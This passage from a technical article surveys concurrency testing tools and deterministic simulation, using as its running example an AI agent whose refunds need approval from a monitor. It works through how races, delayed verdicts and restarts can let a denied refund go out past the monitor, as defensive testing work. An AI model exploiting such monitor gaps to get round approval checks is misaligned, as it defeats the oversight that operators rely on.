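The second system was a library that moves data from one table to another while applications keep using the data. McCutchen and the other developers wrote the P# test alongside the library, and the two took five weeks in total. The test sends random requests to the library and to a simple reference version, and compares the answers.

To evaluate the test, the developers put back eight bugs they had fixed during development and added three invented ones. They ran P# 100,000 times per bug with each of two schedulers, a random walk and one that, like PCT, changed priorities at two random points. The general test found seven of the eight real bugs and none of the invented ones. For the other four, the developers had to write special tests with the right input, because random scheduling did not help when the request that triggers the bug was too rare. The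 same limit applies to testing an agent whose refunds need approval depending on the amount. If the script never requests an amount that triggers a fault, no order of steps can expose it.

Even with the special tests, the random walk scheduler missed four of the eleven bugs, while the priority scheduler found all of them. One bug took the random walk 35 minutes to find and the priority scheduler seven seconds. But another took the random walk less than three minutes and the priority scheduler almost six, so running both is worthwhile.

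The third system was a service built on Azure Service Fabric, a platform that keeps several copies of a service running. Deligiannis and colleagues first had to simulate the platform itself, which took five months and 6,534 lines of code. They found one crash in the service, which its developers had not yet confirmed when the paper appeared. Other services can reuse the simulation, so the work per service should fall over time. Similarly, many developers using an agent framework could test their own approval rules with one good simulation of the model, the monitor and the reviewer.

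Another Azure team went further and used P# to rewrite the component that manages pools of machines for batch jobs. The team reported that testing found hundreds of bugs, many before anyone had added the faulty code to the product. But rewriting a system is a lot of work for better tests. Microsoft later developed P# into Coyote, which changes the compiled program so that C#'s ordinary task functions go through the test scheduler. Azure teams can use Coyote on existing C# code, though they still have to simulate the services that the code depends on.

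### Amazon's storage component

Amazon used Shuttle, its random scheduler for Rust, to test ShardStore, the S3 component that stores customers' data on disk. Shuttle offers a random walk and PCT. Developers change a set of imports to replace Rust's standard threads and locks with Shuttle's versions, which behave the same way but let the test control the order in which threads run. The production build keeps the standard versions.

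In 2021, Amazon's engineers reported that their checks on ShardStore had stopped 16 issues from reaching production. The checks included randomly generated requests and simulated crashes as well as Shuttle, so it's unclear how many of the 16 Shuttle found. The engineers used exhaustive search for small pieces of code and Shuttle for larger tests. Shuttle assumes that all threads see changes to memory in the same order. Real processors don't always guarantee this, so Shuttle misses bugs that occur only when threads see changes in different orders.

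### Java tests that had passed for years

Fray requires no changes to a Java program's source code. A developer adds one line to an existing test, and Fray runs the test repeatedly with different thread orderings. It supports the random walk, PCT, partial-order sampling and SURW schedulers.

Fray's developers ran it on all 2,664 tests that start more than one thread in three widely used projects: Lucene (a search library), Guava (a general-purpose library from Google), and the part of Kafka that processes streams of data. All of these tests normally passed. Each scheduler ran each test for ten minutes, which took 444 hours of computing per scheduler. In 371 of the tests, at least one thread order caused a failure, and these failures came from 18 different bugs. The projects' developers had confirmed 16 of the bugs and fixed 12 when the paper appeared.

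One of the bugs had been in Kafka for about four years. When a program closes a stream, Kafka checks that the stream isn't closed yet and then marks it as closing. If two threads do this at once, the second can pass the check before the first finishes, and then mark the stream as closing after the first has closed it. There is a similar gap between reading the stop flag and committing the refund. Kafka's developers had already written a test that could trigger the bug, but the threads had never run in the necessary order.

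Only partial-order sampling triggered this bug within ten minutes. SURW missed it because Fray's developers had selected 20 memory locations at random, and the test used 91 shared by several threads. SURW found the bug after the developers selected the relevant location by hand.

A Lucene test had failed intermittently since February 2024, and several attempted fixes had not helped. Fray reproduced the failure and recorded the exact order of steps. The developers used this record to find the cause six months after the first report.

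Many of the other failures were less useful. In Guava, 194 tests failed under partial-order sampling, 135 of them because of timed waits. Fray ignores the length of a sleep and lets a timeout occur at any moment, so a thread that sleeps for ten seconds may wake before another thread has done anything. Java's rules allow this, but some developers refused to fix problems that were so unlikely in practice. In a scaffold test, a virtual clock that respects the order of deadlines would avoid most of these reports.

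The projects differ considerably in what the teams had to do and what their tests could not find:

| Tool and system | What the team had to do | What it found | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P# on the Azure storage manager | Simulate the servers, network and timer (684 lines) | The cause of the missing copies | Bugs in the real servers |
| P# on the table library | Write a test and a reference version (2,275 lines) | Seven of eight real bugs with the general test | Bugs that need a rare input |
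| P# on the Fabric service | Simulate the platform (6,534 lines) | One crash, unconfirmed in 2016 | Behaviour missing from the simulation |
| Shuttle on ShardStore | Replace the standard threads and locks | Some of the 16 issues | Effects of memory ordering |
| Fray on three Java projects | Add one line per test | 18 bugs | Unprotected access to shared memory, and tasks that share a thread |

The last entry matters most for agents. By default, Fray switches threads only where they coordinate, for example at a lock, so it can miss bugs in code that uses shared memory without protection. It also missed a bug in a lock for Kotlin, which runs on the same platform as Java. Kotlin can run several tasks on one thread, as an event loop does, and Fray could not reorder those tasks because it only reorders threads.

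If the agent's task and the monitor's task share a thread, a scheduler that only controls threads will run the refund example in the same order for every seed. The test needs a scheduler that can switch tasks at each wait, as Frontrun does for Python.

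## How does deterministic simulation test a whole system?

The schedulers described so far change the order of tasks inside one program. In production, an agent usually depends on several programs on different machines, such as the scaffold, a monitor service and a payment service. Any of them can crash, and the network can delay or lose their messages. Some races appear only if one of these faults happens at a particular moment, so a test has to control the faults as well as the order of steps. Deterministic simulation does this by running the whole system as one program, with simulated time, network, storage and scheduling. A single number, the seed, determines every random choice, so reusing the seed repeats the run.

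### One thread, one clock and one seed

The method became widely known through FoundationDB, a database that spreads data across many machines. According to the 2021 paper *FoundationDB*, the engineers built the simulator before the database. In production, the database code reaches the network, the disk, the clock and the random number generator through a thin layer that calls the operating system. In a test, the engineers replace that layer with a simulated one and leave the code above it unchanged. Several simulated servers then run in a single-threaded process and exchange messages over a simulated network.

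Polar Signals, a company that built its own database in Rust, described a simple version of this design in a 2026 talk. Each component has one function that handles an incoming message and another that does whatever is due at the current time, such as triggering a timeout. Both functions return new messages, which go into a queue, and the simulator chooses which message to deliver next. It can also drop a message, or restart a component so that it loses everything in memory. In production, a different driver calls the same two functions with a real clock and network.

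The simulated clock, like the virtual clock described earlier, skips the time when every component is waiting. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports that its simulations usually run about ten times as fast as real time. Polar Signals can test what happens if a component does nothing for five years.

When a run fails, the developer needs only the seed to repeat it. *Correct and robust, choose both* shows this for FoundationDB, where the developer passes the test name and the seed 1094093328 on the command line. The program then repeats the same errors, message delays and order of tasks.

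FoundationDB runs tens of thousands of simulations every night. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* describes running simulations on every code change and thousands more each night.

### A refund that goes out only after a crash

Suppose a developer has repaired the earlier refund example, so that the scaffold no longer pays while the monitor is still working. The monitor is now a separate service, and the two programs follow these rules:

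- The scaffold sends the refund to the monitor and waits up to three seconds for a verdict.
- If no verdict comes, the scaffold asks whether the monitor has a denial on record. It pays if the answer is no. This saves the cost of a second review.
- The monitor answers that question only after it has finished reviewing the refund.
- The monitor saves each unfinished review to disk, so that it can resume after a restart. Once it has sent a verdict, it deletes the saved review and keeps the verdict in memory.

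One simulated run could go like this:

| Simulated time | Event | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The scaffold sends the refund to the monitor | Test script |
| 1.5 s | The monitor sends "deny", and the network delays it by 4 seconds | Seed (the delay) |
| 2.0 s | The monitor restarts and loses its memory | Seed |
| 3.0 s | The scaffold stops waiting and asks about a denial | Scaffold code |
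| 3.1 s | The monitor finds no denial and answers "no" | Monitor code |
| 3.2 s | The scaffold commits the refund | Scaffold code |
| 5.5 s | "Deny" arrives | Seed (the delay) |

This is a late verdict, although the monitor decided 1.7 seconds before the refund went out. A faster monitor would not have prevented it. If the test records the monitor's decision when the monitor makes it, the condition Deny fails at 3.2 seconds.

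The failure requires both faults, and the restart has to come at the right time:

| Delay of "deny" | Restart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Blocked |
| None | At 2.0 s | Blocked, because "deny" has already arrived |
| 4 seconds | None | Blocked, because the monitor remembers the denial |
| 4 seconds | At 1.0 s | Blocked, because the monitor resumes its review |
| 4 seconds | At 2.0 s | Refund goes out |
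| 4 seconds | At 4.0 s | Blocked, because the monitor has already reported the denial |

A scheduler that only reorders tasks would never find this bug, since the refund is safe in every order unless the monitor restarts.

Injecting random faults exposes this failure fairly quickly. Suppose each run simulates one minute and contains one refund. The simulator delays one verdict in ten past the three-second limit and restarts the monitor once, at a random moment. The restart falls in the dangerous 1.5 seconds in one run out of 40. The verdict is also delayed in a tenth of those runs, so the refund goes out in one run out of 400. About 1,200 runs then give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Those runs would take 20 hours in real time, but a minute if the simulator completes each one in 50 milliseconds.

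Polar Signals also simulates a fault in which the storage service saves the data but loses the confirmation, so the sender has to try again. If a payment service commits a refund and the confirmation is lost in the same way, a scaffold that retries may pay the refund twice, which breaks the condition Once.

Jepsen distinguishes between definite and indefinite errors. After a definite error, such as a refused connection, the operation has not happened and never will. After an indefinite error, such as a timeout, it may have happened already or may happen later. A simulated payment service should produce both kinds, because if it only refuses connections, no retry in the test can cause a duplicate payment.

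### Which faults to inject

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai of Amazon, gives one reason to spend most of the testing effort on faults. It cites a 2014 study of distributed systems in which mishandled nonfatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures. Code for normal operation is simpler than error-handling code, and tests and users run it far more often.

FoundationDB's simulator crashes and restarts single machines, racks and whole data centres. It also cuts or slows network connections, and can corrupt data that a machine had not finished saving when it restarted. The most productive failure pattern, "swizzle-clogging", came out of an informal contest among the engineers. It picks a random group of machines, stops their network connections one after another over a few seconds, and then restores them in a different random order.

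Real faults often come in groups. *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*, a set of notes on a talk by the FoundationDB engineer Will Wilson, gives the examples of a bad batch of disks and a humidity problem in a data centre. Several failures in a row are hard to arrange with real machines but easy in a simulation. If an agent and its monitor use the same model provider, an overload at that provider could slow both down together.

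The engineers also planted faults inside the database code, a technique they call "buggification". At many places in the code, the simulator can trigger unusual but permitted behavior, such as returning an error from an operation that nearly always succeeds or giving a setting an extreme value. Each run switches on a different random selection of these places and varies the number of machines and the workload. A scaffold's approval store could similarly be made to return "busy" sometimes, or to allow only one pending approval.

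Injecting faults too often makes the test worse, because the database spends all its time recovering and reaches only a few different states. FoundationDB's engineers therefore tuned the fault rates carefully. To check the result, they can add a line of code that counts the runs that reach a certain condition, such as a full buffer. In the refund example, such a line could count the runs in which a restarted monitor reports that it has no denial. If the count is zero after a night of testing, the simulation has not tested that case, and the developer has to change the faults or the workload.

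Wilson, quoted in *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?*, says that most of the work on FoundationDB's simulator went into finding what the tests did not cover. He considers ordinary code coverage (the share of the program's branches that a test runs) a poor guide. In the refund example, for instance, two runs can together execute every line of code involved without either exposing the bug. One might include a query about a denial but no restart, and the other a monitor restart but no delayed verdict.

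### Design for simulation, or simulate the whole machine?

One way to simulate a whole system deterministically is to write its software so that a simulator can replace everything unpredictable around it, as FoundationDB and the financial database TigerBeetle do. The other is to run unmodified software in a virtual machine that behaves identically every time. Antithesis, a company Wilson co-founded in 2018, sells this as a service. Its virtual machine simulates the hardware, the network and the clock, so existing programs can run in it with all their threads.

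| | Software designed for simulation | Deterministic virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Code under test | Everything above the layer that reaches the network, disk and clock | The complete, unmodified program |
| Threads | The system has to run on one thread | The program keeps its own threads |
| What a test can observe | The full state of every component | Replies and logs, plus whatever the program's own assertions check |
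| Main cost | Designing the software around the simulator | Paying for the service and writing workloads |
| Stand-ins required | All services outside the simulation | Services outside the virtual machine |

Antithesis' *Deterministic simulation testing* calls the first route "generally impractical for systems already in production". Antithesis sells the alternative, but its claim is supported by Polar Signals, which found time especially hard to control in software whose developers had not planned for it from the start.

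Polar Signals admired Antithesis's product but could not afford it. Since it was already writing a new database, it built its own simulator. The company said in its talk that its earlier approach, modifying Go's runtime, had brought most of the benefits with less work on the program itself. It found the new design easier to debug, but developers have to think of the whole system as components that exchange messages, which takes some getting used to.

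The first route also lets the test inspect more of the system. Besides the internal assertions described earlier, TigerBeetle checks whether each copy of the database repairs itself. If a copy is still missing a block of data at the end of a run, the simulator searches all the other copies for it. The test fails if any of them has the block intact, since the damaged copy should have fetched it. Developers can also write an exact scenario in 30 to 40 lines and get a result within milliseconds.

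A program's own assertions run inside Antithesis's virtual machine, so Antithesis can check a system from the inside, although TigerBeetle groups it with tools that test only from the outside. Developers can also mark states that at least some runs should reach. Comparing the internal state of two servers at the same moment is harder in Antithesis than in a simulator that holds both servers in its memory, where it takes one line of code.

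The second route would probably suit an existing Python scaffold better. Such a scaffold may run the monitor on an event loop and the payment tool on a worker thread, which the Python tools described earlier don't handle well. For a new scaffold, designing for simulation takes less work and lets a test read the list of pending approvals directly.

### FoundationDB's record

Wilson says that customers reported only one or two bugs in the database in the company's entire history. Antithesis' *We've built bug-free software. So can you* puts the number at one before Apple bought FoundationDB in 2015. Both counts come from people who now sell simulation testing, and both exclude bugs that customers didn't report, such as any the engineers found in production themselves.

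There is little outside evidence to compare them with. According to Wilson, Kyle Kingsbury, who runs the database testing project Jepsen, did not test FoundationDB because he didn't expect to find anything. His reported expectation is a favorable expert opinion rather than a test result.

FoundationDB estimates that it has run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours of simulation. The estimate is high partly because the company counts the unusual severity of its simulated faults as additional time. It reflects a lot of effort by the company, but it can't be compared with hours of ordinary testing.

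FoundationDB measures speed in nightly tests outside its simulation, and it tests hardware failures separately too. An agent developer would need a similar division. A simulation can show that a denied refund never goes out, but only measurements of the real services show how often the monitor misses its three-second limit.

### What MongoDB and Amazon report

Jesse, an engineer, evaluated Antithesis in 2020 for one of its customers, the database company MongoDB. *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference* (Jesse, 2025) reports that MongoDB then had several very rare bugs in the code that copies data between servers. One had appeared once in tens of thousands of hours of stress testing. Antithesis found these bugs reliably in about 24 hours.

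This is good evidence that the method can reproduce rare bugs, which often go unfixed because developers can't reproduce them. It doesn't show how fast the method is, because a day on the service may involve many machines working in parallel. The bugs were also already known, so the evaluation doesn't show how many unknown ones the service would have found.

Antithesis says it found several serious bugs in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum before a major upgrade in 2022, including some that could have been catastrophic. This vendor claim comes from the summary of an episode of the podcast SE Radio with Wilson.

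Amazon began using deterministic simulation around 2010, for an internal service that manages locks. Brooker and Desai describe the method as widely used at the company. Developers often test one scenario, such as a participant failing at a certain stage of a protocol, and specify an order of events that has caused bugs before. They can also let the test framework try random orders, or all of them. This lets developers test delays and failures when they build the code, well before the parts run together.

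Brooker and Desai don't say how many bugs simulation found, so their account is evidence that Amazon uses the method but not that it works well. They report that many experienced engineers have never heard of it when they join Amazon. The company also tests complete services by injecting faults into real systems. Amazon.com ran 733 of these experiments before Prime Day 2024.

### What Jepsen still found in TigerBeetle

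The best public evidence of what a thorough simulation misses comes from TigerBeetle, a database. The company behind it paid Jepsen to test it from the outside, and Jepsen published the results in 2025. Jepsen's Kingsbury ran real clusters of three to six servers, killed and paused processes, changed clocks and damaged files. He compared the database's answers with those of a separate model of it, which took more than 1,600 lines of code.

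The database's main guarantee held, but Jepsen found seven crashes and two safety problems. Some queries left out records, and a debugging function added for these tests returned wrong timestamps, though this second problem was minor. TigerBeetle has since fixed or documented everything except that its client library retries requests forever.

Several of the findings reveal a specific gap in the company's own tests:

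| What Jepsen found | Gap in TigerBeetle's tests |
|---|---|
| Queries with two filters left out records | The generated records were too regular |
| Servers crashed after one bit changed in unused disk space | The simulator damaged whole disk sectors |
| Servers crashed during upgrades | Random tests did not cover upgrades between versions |
| One failed server slowed every request | The simulator had no tests of speed under faults |

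In the disk crash, a milder fault did more harm than a severe one. The database repaired the data when the simulator damaged a whole sector, because the checksum no longer matched. But the checksum doesn't cover unused space, so it still matched when Jepsen changed a single bit there. The database then crashed on an assertion that unused space must contain only zeros. A test of an agent could have the same gap if it simulates a monitor that is completely down, but never one that returns half an answer.

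The slowdown could cause trouble for any program that relies on the database. In one test, Jepsen stopped one server out of five, and the fastest responses went from less than a millisecond to ten seconds. In a busier cluster of three, requests took roughly a hundred seconds. A scaffold with a three-second limit would time out on such a request before it could confirm whether the payment had gone through. The client library makes this worse by retrying when a server refuses the connection, instead of returning an error. A refused connection is a definite error, meaning that nothing has happened, but the scaffold gets only a timeout, which leaves the outcome unknown.

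Jepsen attributes much of TigerBeetle's robustness to its extensive testing, including the simulator. The comparison can't show how many bugs the simulator had already removed, because nobody tested a version developed without it. Jepsen also cautions that its method can show that bugs exist but not that there are none.

### From a missing record to a repair

TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes the query bug from its first symptom to its repair. Jepsen created a transfer of 178 units, and the database confirmed it. A few minutes later, a query that should have found the transfer returned no results. In further runs, this happened only when a query filtered on two or more fields, such as an account number and a label.

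TigerBeetle keeps a sorted index for each field. To answer a query with two filters, it scans both indexes and collects the records that appear in both. If the next match in one index is far ahead, it skips forward to the same place in the other. After some of these skips, an error in checking the limits of the search made TigerBeetle treat an index as finished when it still had data. The query then ended early and returned only some of the results, or none.

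Of about 20 programs that test TigerBeetle with random data, four performed queries, and two of those, including the company's simulator, the VOPR, combined several filters. The VOPR prepared its queries in advance and gave each new transfer the fields of exactly one of them, so the test could check the answers by counting transfers. But this also meant that matching records were always next to one another in every index. No index ever had to skip ahead, so the faulty check never gave a wrong result, whatever seed the developers used.

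The developers rewrote one of the test programs to create random records, send random queries and compare each answer with a detailed model. The new program reproduced the bug at once. Because the failure was repeatable, the developers could isolate its cause and split the faulty check into two cases. The search now stops if it has covered everything and continues if a skip has moved the limits. Version 0.16.17 included the fix.

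The database had been losing results even on healthy clusters, so the simulator's many faults and random orders did not help find the bug. The test data needed more ordinary variety. A simulated refund service could easily have the same problem. If every test customer has only one pending refund, a scaffold that looks up approvals by customer instead of by refund will pass with every seed. In production, approving a customer's small refund could then also release a large one.

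A bug that Jepsen finds can be hard to reproduce because Jepsen tests real machines and can't control the order of events. Kingsbury, TigerBeetle and Antithesis have therefore begun to run Jepsen's tests inside Antithesis's virtual machine. This would combine independent checks with exact replay, but the work was still at an early stage when Jepsen published its report.

### When the simulated world is wrong

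A simulated disk, network or payment service behaves the way its developer thinks the real one does. If the developer is wrong, the system can pass a test in every simulated run and still fail in production.

Storage is a common source of such mistakes. When a program writes data, the operating system may keep it in memory before saving it to disk, and a power failure before then destroys it. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025) reports that NATS, a system that passes messages between programs, by default saved data to disk only once every two minutes, although it had already confirmed the messages to their senders. One power failure, combined with a paused process or a broken network connection, could lose confirmed messages. A simulation in which every write reaches the disk immediately would never show this loss. FoundationDB's simulator reproduces the problem by corrupting unsaved data when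 a machine restarts.

Similarly, the bug in the refund example appears only if the simulated monitor loses its stored verdicts when it restarts. If the developer implements a restart as a short pause, the monitor still has the denial stored, and the refund is blocked in every run.

External services limit both routes. Antithesis says its customers have to replace outside dependencies with stand-ins. An agent relies on several services that its developer can't run locally, such as the model provider and the payment company. A stand-in for the payment company might treat two requests with the same identifier as one refund, because the company promises this in its documentation. The developer has to use a test account at the payment company to check whether the real service does the same for a retry that comes a day later.

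The opposite error is also possible. Polar Signals notes that its simulator may test sequences of events that could never occur in reality.

### When the same seed gives a different run

Replay works only if nothing outside the simulator's control affects the run. Polar Signals found that some uncontrolled variation comes from ordinary programming language features. For example, a program may go through the entries of a hash map, a common structure for looking up data, in a different order each time it runs. If a scaffold keeps its pending approvals in a hash map and processes them one by one, the same seed can produce a different sequence of refunds.

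Like Joshi, the company checks for this by repeating each run and comparing the lists of events. Its developers can then remove the cause of any difference before they need to replay a real failure.

*Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a check that takes less work. At the end of each simulation, the program draws one more number from its random number generator and records it as a fingerprint. If two runs with the same seed drew different amounts of random numbers, their fingerprints will almost certainly differ. The developers also inspected some outputs by hand. They found one violation, in December 2023, and investigated it with high priority.

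The fingerprint can miss a difference that doesn't change how many random numbers the program draws. For example, two refunds might swap places while each still draws one random delay. Comparing the complete list of events is safer for a race test, and it adds little work because the test already records decisions and commits.

Even a repeatable failure can be hard to understand. Polar Signals starts each simulation with 64 events, which may lead to hundreds more, so its developers turn the list of events into a diagram that shows the messages between components and marks restarts.

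A seed may produce a different run after the code changes, so seeds that passed on an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Developers have to keep running new simulations for as long as they change the software.

### Agent systems in 2026

As of December 2026, no team seems to have published a deterministic simulation of a complete agent system, with the scaffold, the monitor and the outside services all controlled by one seed. Some recent work covers parts of such a system.

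*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a way to control agents' tool calls through written policies, and it injects faults while replaying recorded workflows. A tool can time out, return damaged output, hit a rate limit, or fail once and then succeed. It can also complete only part of a change and then report an error, which would test whether a scaffold repeats the completed part. A seed determines the faults, and the program logs each one.

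The paper gives two settings for fault rates. Under the mild setting, a tool call has a 3% chance of timing out and a 1% chance of a partial change. Under the harsh one, the chances are 10% and 5%. With the other faults included, nearly 30% of runs with ten tool calls would be free of faults under the mild setting, but at most about 1% under the harsh one. FoundationDB's warning about excessive faults applies here, because many runs under the harsh setting may go wrong before the agent requests a refund. The published settings also control only which calls fail, not the order in which the scaffold's tasks run.

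Joshi's tests of a desktop scaffold, described earlier, come closer to simulation. They cover 30 design decisions, such as how a turn ends and what a stop button must prevent. For 24 of the 30, the recorded evidence comes only from scripted models. Joshi then applied a broader checklist of 30 items to the same scaffold. Eleven held, 14 did not, and five remained untested.

One of the failures occurred when the connection closed mid-reply with no reason given. The scaffold stored the partial text and displayed it as a complete answer. The original tests missed this fault because they covered only interrupted replies that the scaffold already recognized as interrupted.

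## Which method finds more for the same effort?

Exhaustive search, random scheduling and simulation can all find races that ordinary tests miss. The best choice for a team with limited time depends partly on how complicated real bugs are. If most bugs require only a few events to happen in the wrong order, a search can be useful without covering every long sequence.

### How many events does a real bug need?

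*Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs in the database MySQL, the web server Apache, Mozilla's browser software and the office suite OpenOffice. For 92% of the bugs, enforcing a certain order among four or fewer memory accesses guaranteed the failure. For 96%, enforcing a certain order between two threads was enough.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, resembles an agent scaffold more closely because it runs a program's code on an event loop. *A Comprehensive Study on Real World Concurrency Bugs in Node.js* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2017) examined 57 bugs from 53 projects. Putting at most four events in a particular order triggered 53 of the bugs, and 21 needed only two events. Of the 28 bugs that needed two requests at the same time, 18 were easy to provoke because they occurred when the requests were identical, like two clicks on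 "Approve".

Nearly all of these bugs occurred because outside operations ran, or returned their results, in an unexpected order. The order in which the event loop handled events already waiting caused only three. A test of a JavaScript scaffold should therefore concentrate on when the model, the monitor and the payment service reply.

In *TaxDC* (2016), Leesatapornwongsa, Lukman, Lu and Gunawi studied 104 bugs from four distributed systems. According to the summary in *Paper Review* (2021), untimely events caused most of them.

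### Why small groups of events help, and when they don't

Suppose a run contains 50 events that can happen in any order. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, but only 5.5 million ways to pick four events and put them in order, and each run tests many of these at once. If all orders are equally likely, one run has a 1 in 24 chance of putting four particular events in the order that triggers a bug, so 71 runs give a 95% chance of triggering the bug at least once.

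Real programs restrict the order of events, which can make the order that triggers a bug much less likely. This is why a random walk so rarely produces a late verdict when the agent takes 20 steps, even though that bug needs only one ordering constraint.

The bug studies probably also make bugs look simpler than they are. Lu's and Wang's teams both chose reports that explained the bug well enough to analyse. Wang's team started with 214 reports of concurrency bugs and dropped 157 that lacked enough information. A bug that needs ten events in a certain order is harder to reproduce and explain, so it is less likely to be included.

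Triggering a bug may also take more than running steps in the right order. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that two threads were enough for 98.5% of 200 bugs. But 27.5% also needed an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work, and 45% could not occur in the virtual machines of a leading automated testing service. In an agent test, a monitor restart could be the equivalent of the interrupt, and a stand-in for the payment service could hide bugs as those virtual machines do.

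Twenty-three of the Node.js bugs involved conflicts over databases or files. A search that tracks only variables in memory would miss these conflicts, so the developer has to tell the tool about the stored approvals, just as they do for the test's log.

### How well plain random scheduling does

In *Concurrency Testing Using Schedule Bounding*, Thomson, Donaldson and Betts (2014) compared search methods on 52 programs with known bugs, allowing each method 10,000 runs per program. A random walk found 45 bugs, as many as the best systematic method, although they had expected it to do badly.

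*Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers* repeated the comparison on 49 programs, this time with PCT and a limit of 100,000 runs per program (10,000 for two slow ones). Delay bounding, one of the systematic methods, starts from a fixed scheduling rule and limits how often a run may depart from it.

| Method | Bugs found in 49 programs |
|---|---|
| PCT, depth 3 | 48 |
| PCT, depth 2 | 46 |
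| Delay bounding | 45 |
| Random walk | 43 |
| Preemption bounding | 38 |
| Systematic search without a limit on switches | 33 |
| PCT, depth 1 | 24 |

With only 1,000 runs per program, the random walk found 42 bugs and delay bounding found 40. Some of the random walk's success came from easy programs, since in 18 of the 49, more than half of the random runs triggered the bug. Without those 18, PCT at depth 3 found 30 of the remaining 31 bugs, delay bounding found 27, and the random walk found 25.

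One bug that the random walk missed occurs only if a thread stops early and stays stopped until the other threads have finished. A random walk almost always resumes the thread too soon. A verdict that arrives late, after a long agent task, follows the same pattern, so a scaffold test shouldn't rely on a random walk alone.

Exhaustive search can do better than the table shows, because Thomson and colleagues didn't test partial-order reduction. They also had to leave out eight programs with features such as network communication, multiple processes or event libraries. An agent scaffold may have all three, so preparing it for any of these methods could take more work than running the search.

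### Newer comparisons disagree about the best scheduler

Fray's developers ran each of the Java tests described earlier with four random schedulers, so these tests also allow a comparison. The third column leaves out failures caused by timed waits.

| Scheduler | Tests that failed | Without timed waits | Distinct bugs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-order sampling | 363 | 159 | 17 |
| SURW | 368 | 137 | 11 |
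| Random walk | 291 | 141 | 11 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 323 | 125 | 9 |

SURW made the most tests fail, but it found no more distinct bugs than the random walk. PCT, which did best in the study by Thomson and colleagues, came last. A difference of two bugs could be luck, but partial-order sampling had a clear lead.

With five hours per program, *REINS* and its language model triggered 769 of 1,500 planted bugs, compared with 731 for SURW, 439 for the random walk and 413 for PCT at depth 3. The random walk and PCT found little more after the first hour. *REINS* found nothing in the first five minutes, while its model was analyzing the program, and overtook SURW after 60 to 90 minutes. All the methods had the same amount of time, but *REINS* also needed its language model to process more than 150 million tokens on some programs.

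Controlling the order of steps at all seems to matter more than the choice of scheduler. In the Fray comparison, the recording tool rr, which shuffles thread priorities from outside the Java system, made only five tests fail. *SysPro* (2026) compared a tool for reproducing reported races between processes with running the processes repeatedly. In two hours per bug, the tool reproduced 18 of 19 bugs and the repeated runs reproduced none. The tool used the bug reports, so this result doesn't show whether it can discover new bugs.

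Since no scheduler did best in every comparison, a test should switch between several. Adding another scheduler takes little work once a tool controls the order of steps. One of Fray's developers added SURW in a day, with about 200 lines of code.

### What a clean result means

If an exhaustive search finishes without finding a failure, no order of steps in that test breaks the checked conditions. This result covers only one script with one set of inputs. For example, searching a script with a single click on "Approve" doesn't test what happens with two clicks.

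A random search gives a statistical limit instead. Suppose each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs all pass is then (1 − p)^N. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

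Thomson and colleagues point out that runs with different random seeds are independent. Repeating seeds already used on the same code adds nothing. Runs also aren't independent when a search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one.

The limit applies only to the scheduler that chose the orders, so it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs in production. In the refund example with 20 agent steps, a random walk produces a late verdict once in about 95,000 runs, so 10,000 runs have a 90% chance of finding nothing. The limit of 0.03% would be correct for the random walk, but PCT at depth 1 produces a late verdict in half of its runs, and a slow monitor in production could let nearly every forbidden refund go out.

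Enough clean runs with PCT can also rule out a class of bugs with 95% confidence, such as those of depth 2 in the earlier example with three tasks and 1,000 steps. Clean runs of a random walk can't do this for long tasks, because the minimum chance of finding even a shallow bug is practically zero.

### Can a language model find the race by reading the code?

Most of this searching would be unnecessary if a language model could find races in the source code. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) cites evidence from Jain and Purandare (2026) that current models reliably detect data races and deadlocks when they can see the whole program. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. The refund example, however, has no data race if both tasks run on one thread. To find the flaw, the model would have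 to know that the refund must wait for a verdict.

Pinto observed the coding agent Claude Code investigating eight database incidents in a system of about 406,000 lines of code that sends marketing messages. Five of the incidents depended on concurrency, and the agent's first diagnosis was wrong in all five. In one, the program read a batch of rows in advance, and another process deleted some of them before the program could update them. The agent first blamed an older, unrelated problem.

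The agent could read any file, but it couldn't see which locks the database held when a failure happened. Pinto concludes that this lack of access was the most widespread obstacle, although the agent also made reasoning errors in four of the five cases. The sample is small, and Pinto both directed the agent and judged its mistakes. About 79% of the model calls went to a DeepSeek model that the company favoured for its low cost, so a stronger model might have guessed better.

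An experiment in *REINS* tested how much a model gains from seeing real runs. It used five versions of a video encoder with 100 planted bugs in total, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model:

| Method | Bugs triggered |
|---|---|
| Full *REINS* | 68 |
| *REINS* without reading the code | 56 |
| General agent with the same scheduler | 46 |
| *REINS* without records of real runs | 41 |
| Random walk | 30 |

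Without records of real runs, the model often suggested orders of events that could not occur with the given input. Even the full version triggered a failure for fewer than one in five of the 159 suspected bugs it tested. A race that a model reports is therefore worth testing but isn't a confirmed bug, and a model's approval of the code doesn't prove that the code has no races.

### Can a language model write the test?

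Models may save more time by writing the test harness, the code that sets up a test and calls the software. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) had agents write harnesses for 29 open-source libraries, then checked the harnesses by hand. One agent collected the rules for using each library from its code and documentation, a second wrote the harness, and a third expressed the rules about call order in temporal logic. The system then combined their work.

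Lim and colleagues wanted new harnesses because existing ones often cover only one way of using a library. In their example, a harness opens a data source, reads from it once and closes it. An agent can prove that this harness never crashes, but the library still reads past the end of the data when a program reads twice. A refund harness that always approves exactly once has the same weakness, so it needs to allow any realistic sequence of approvals, rejections, cancellations and restarts.

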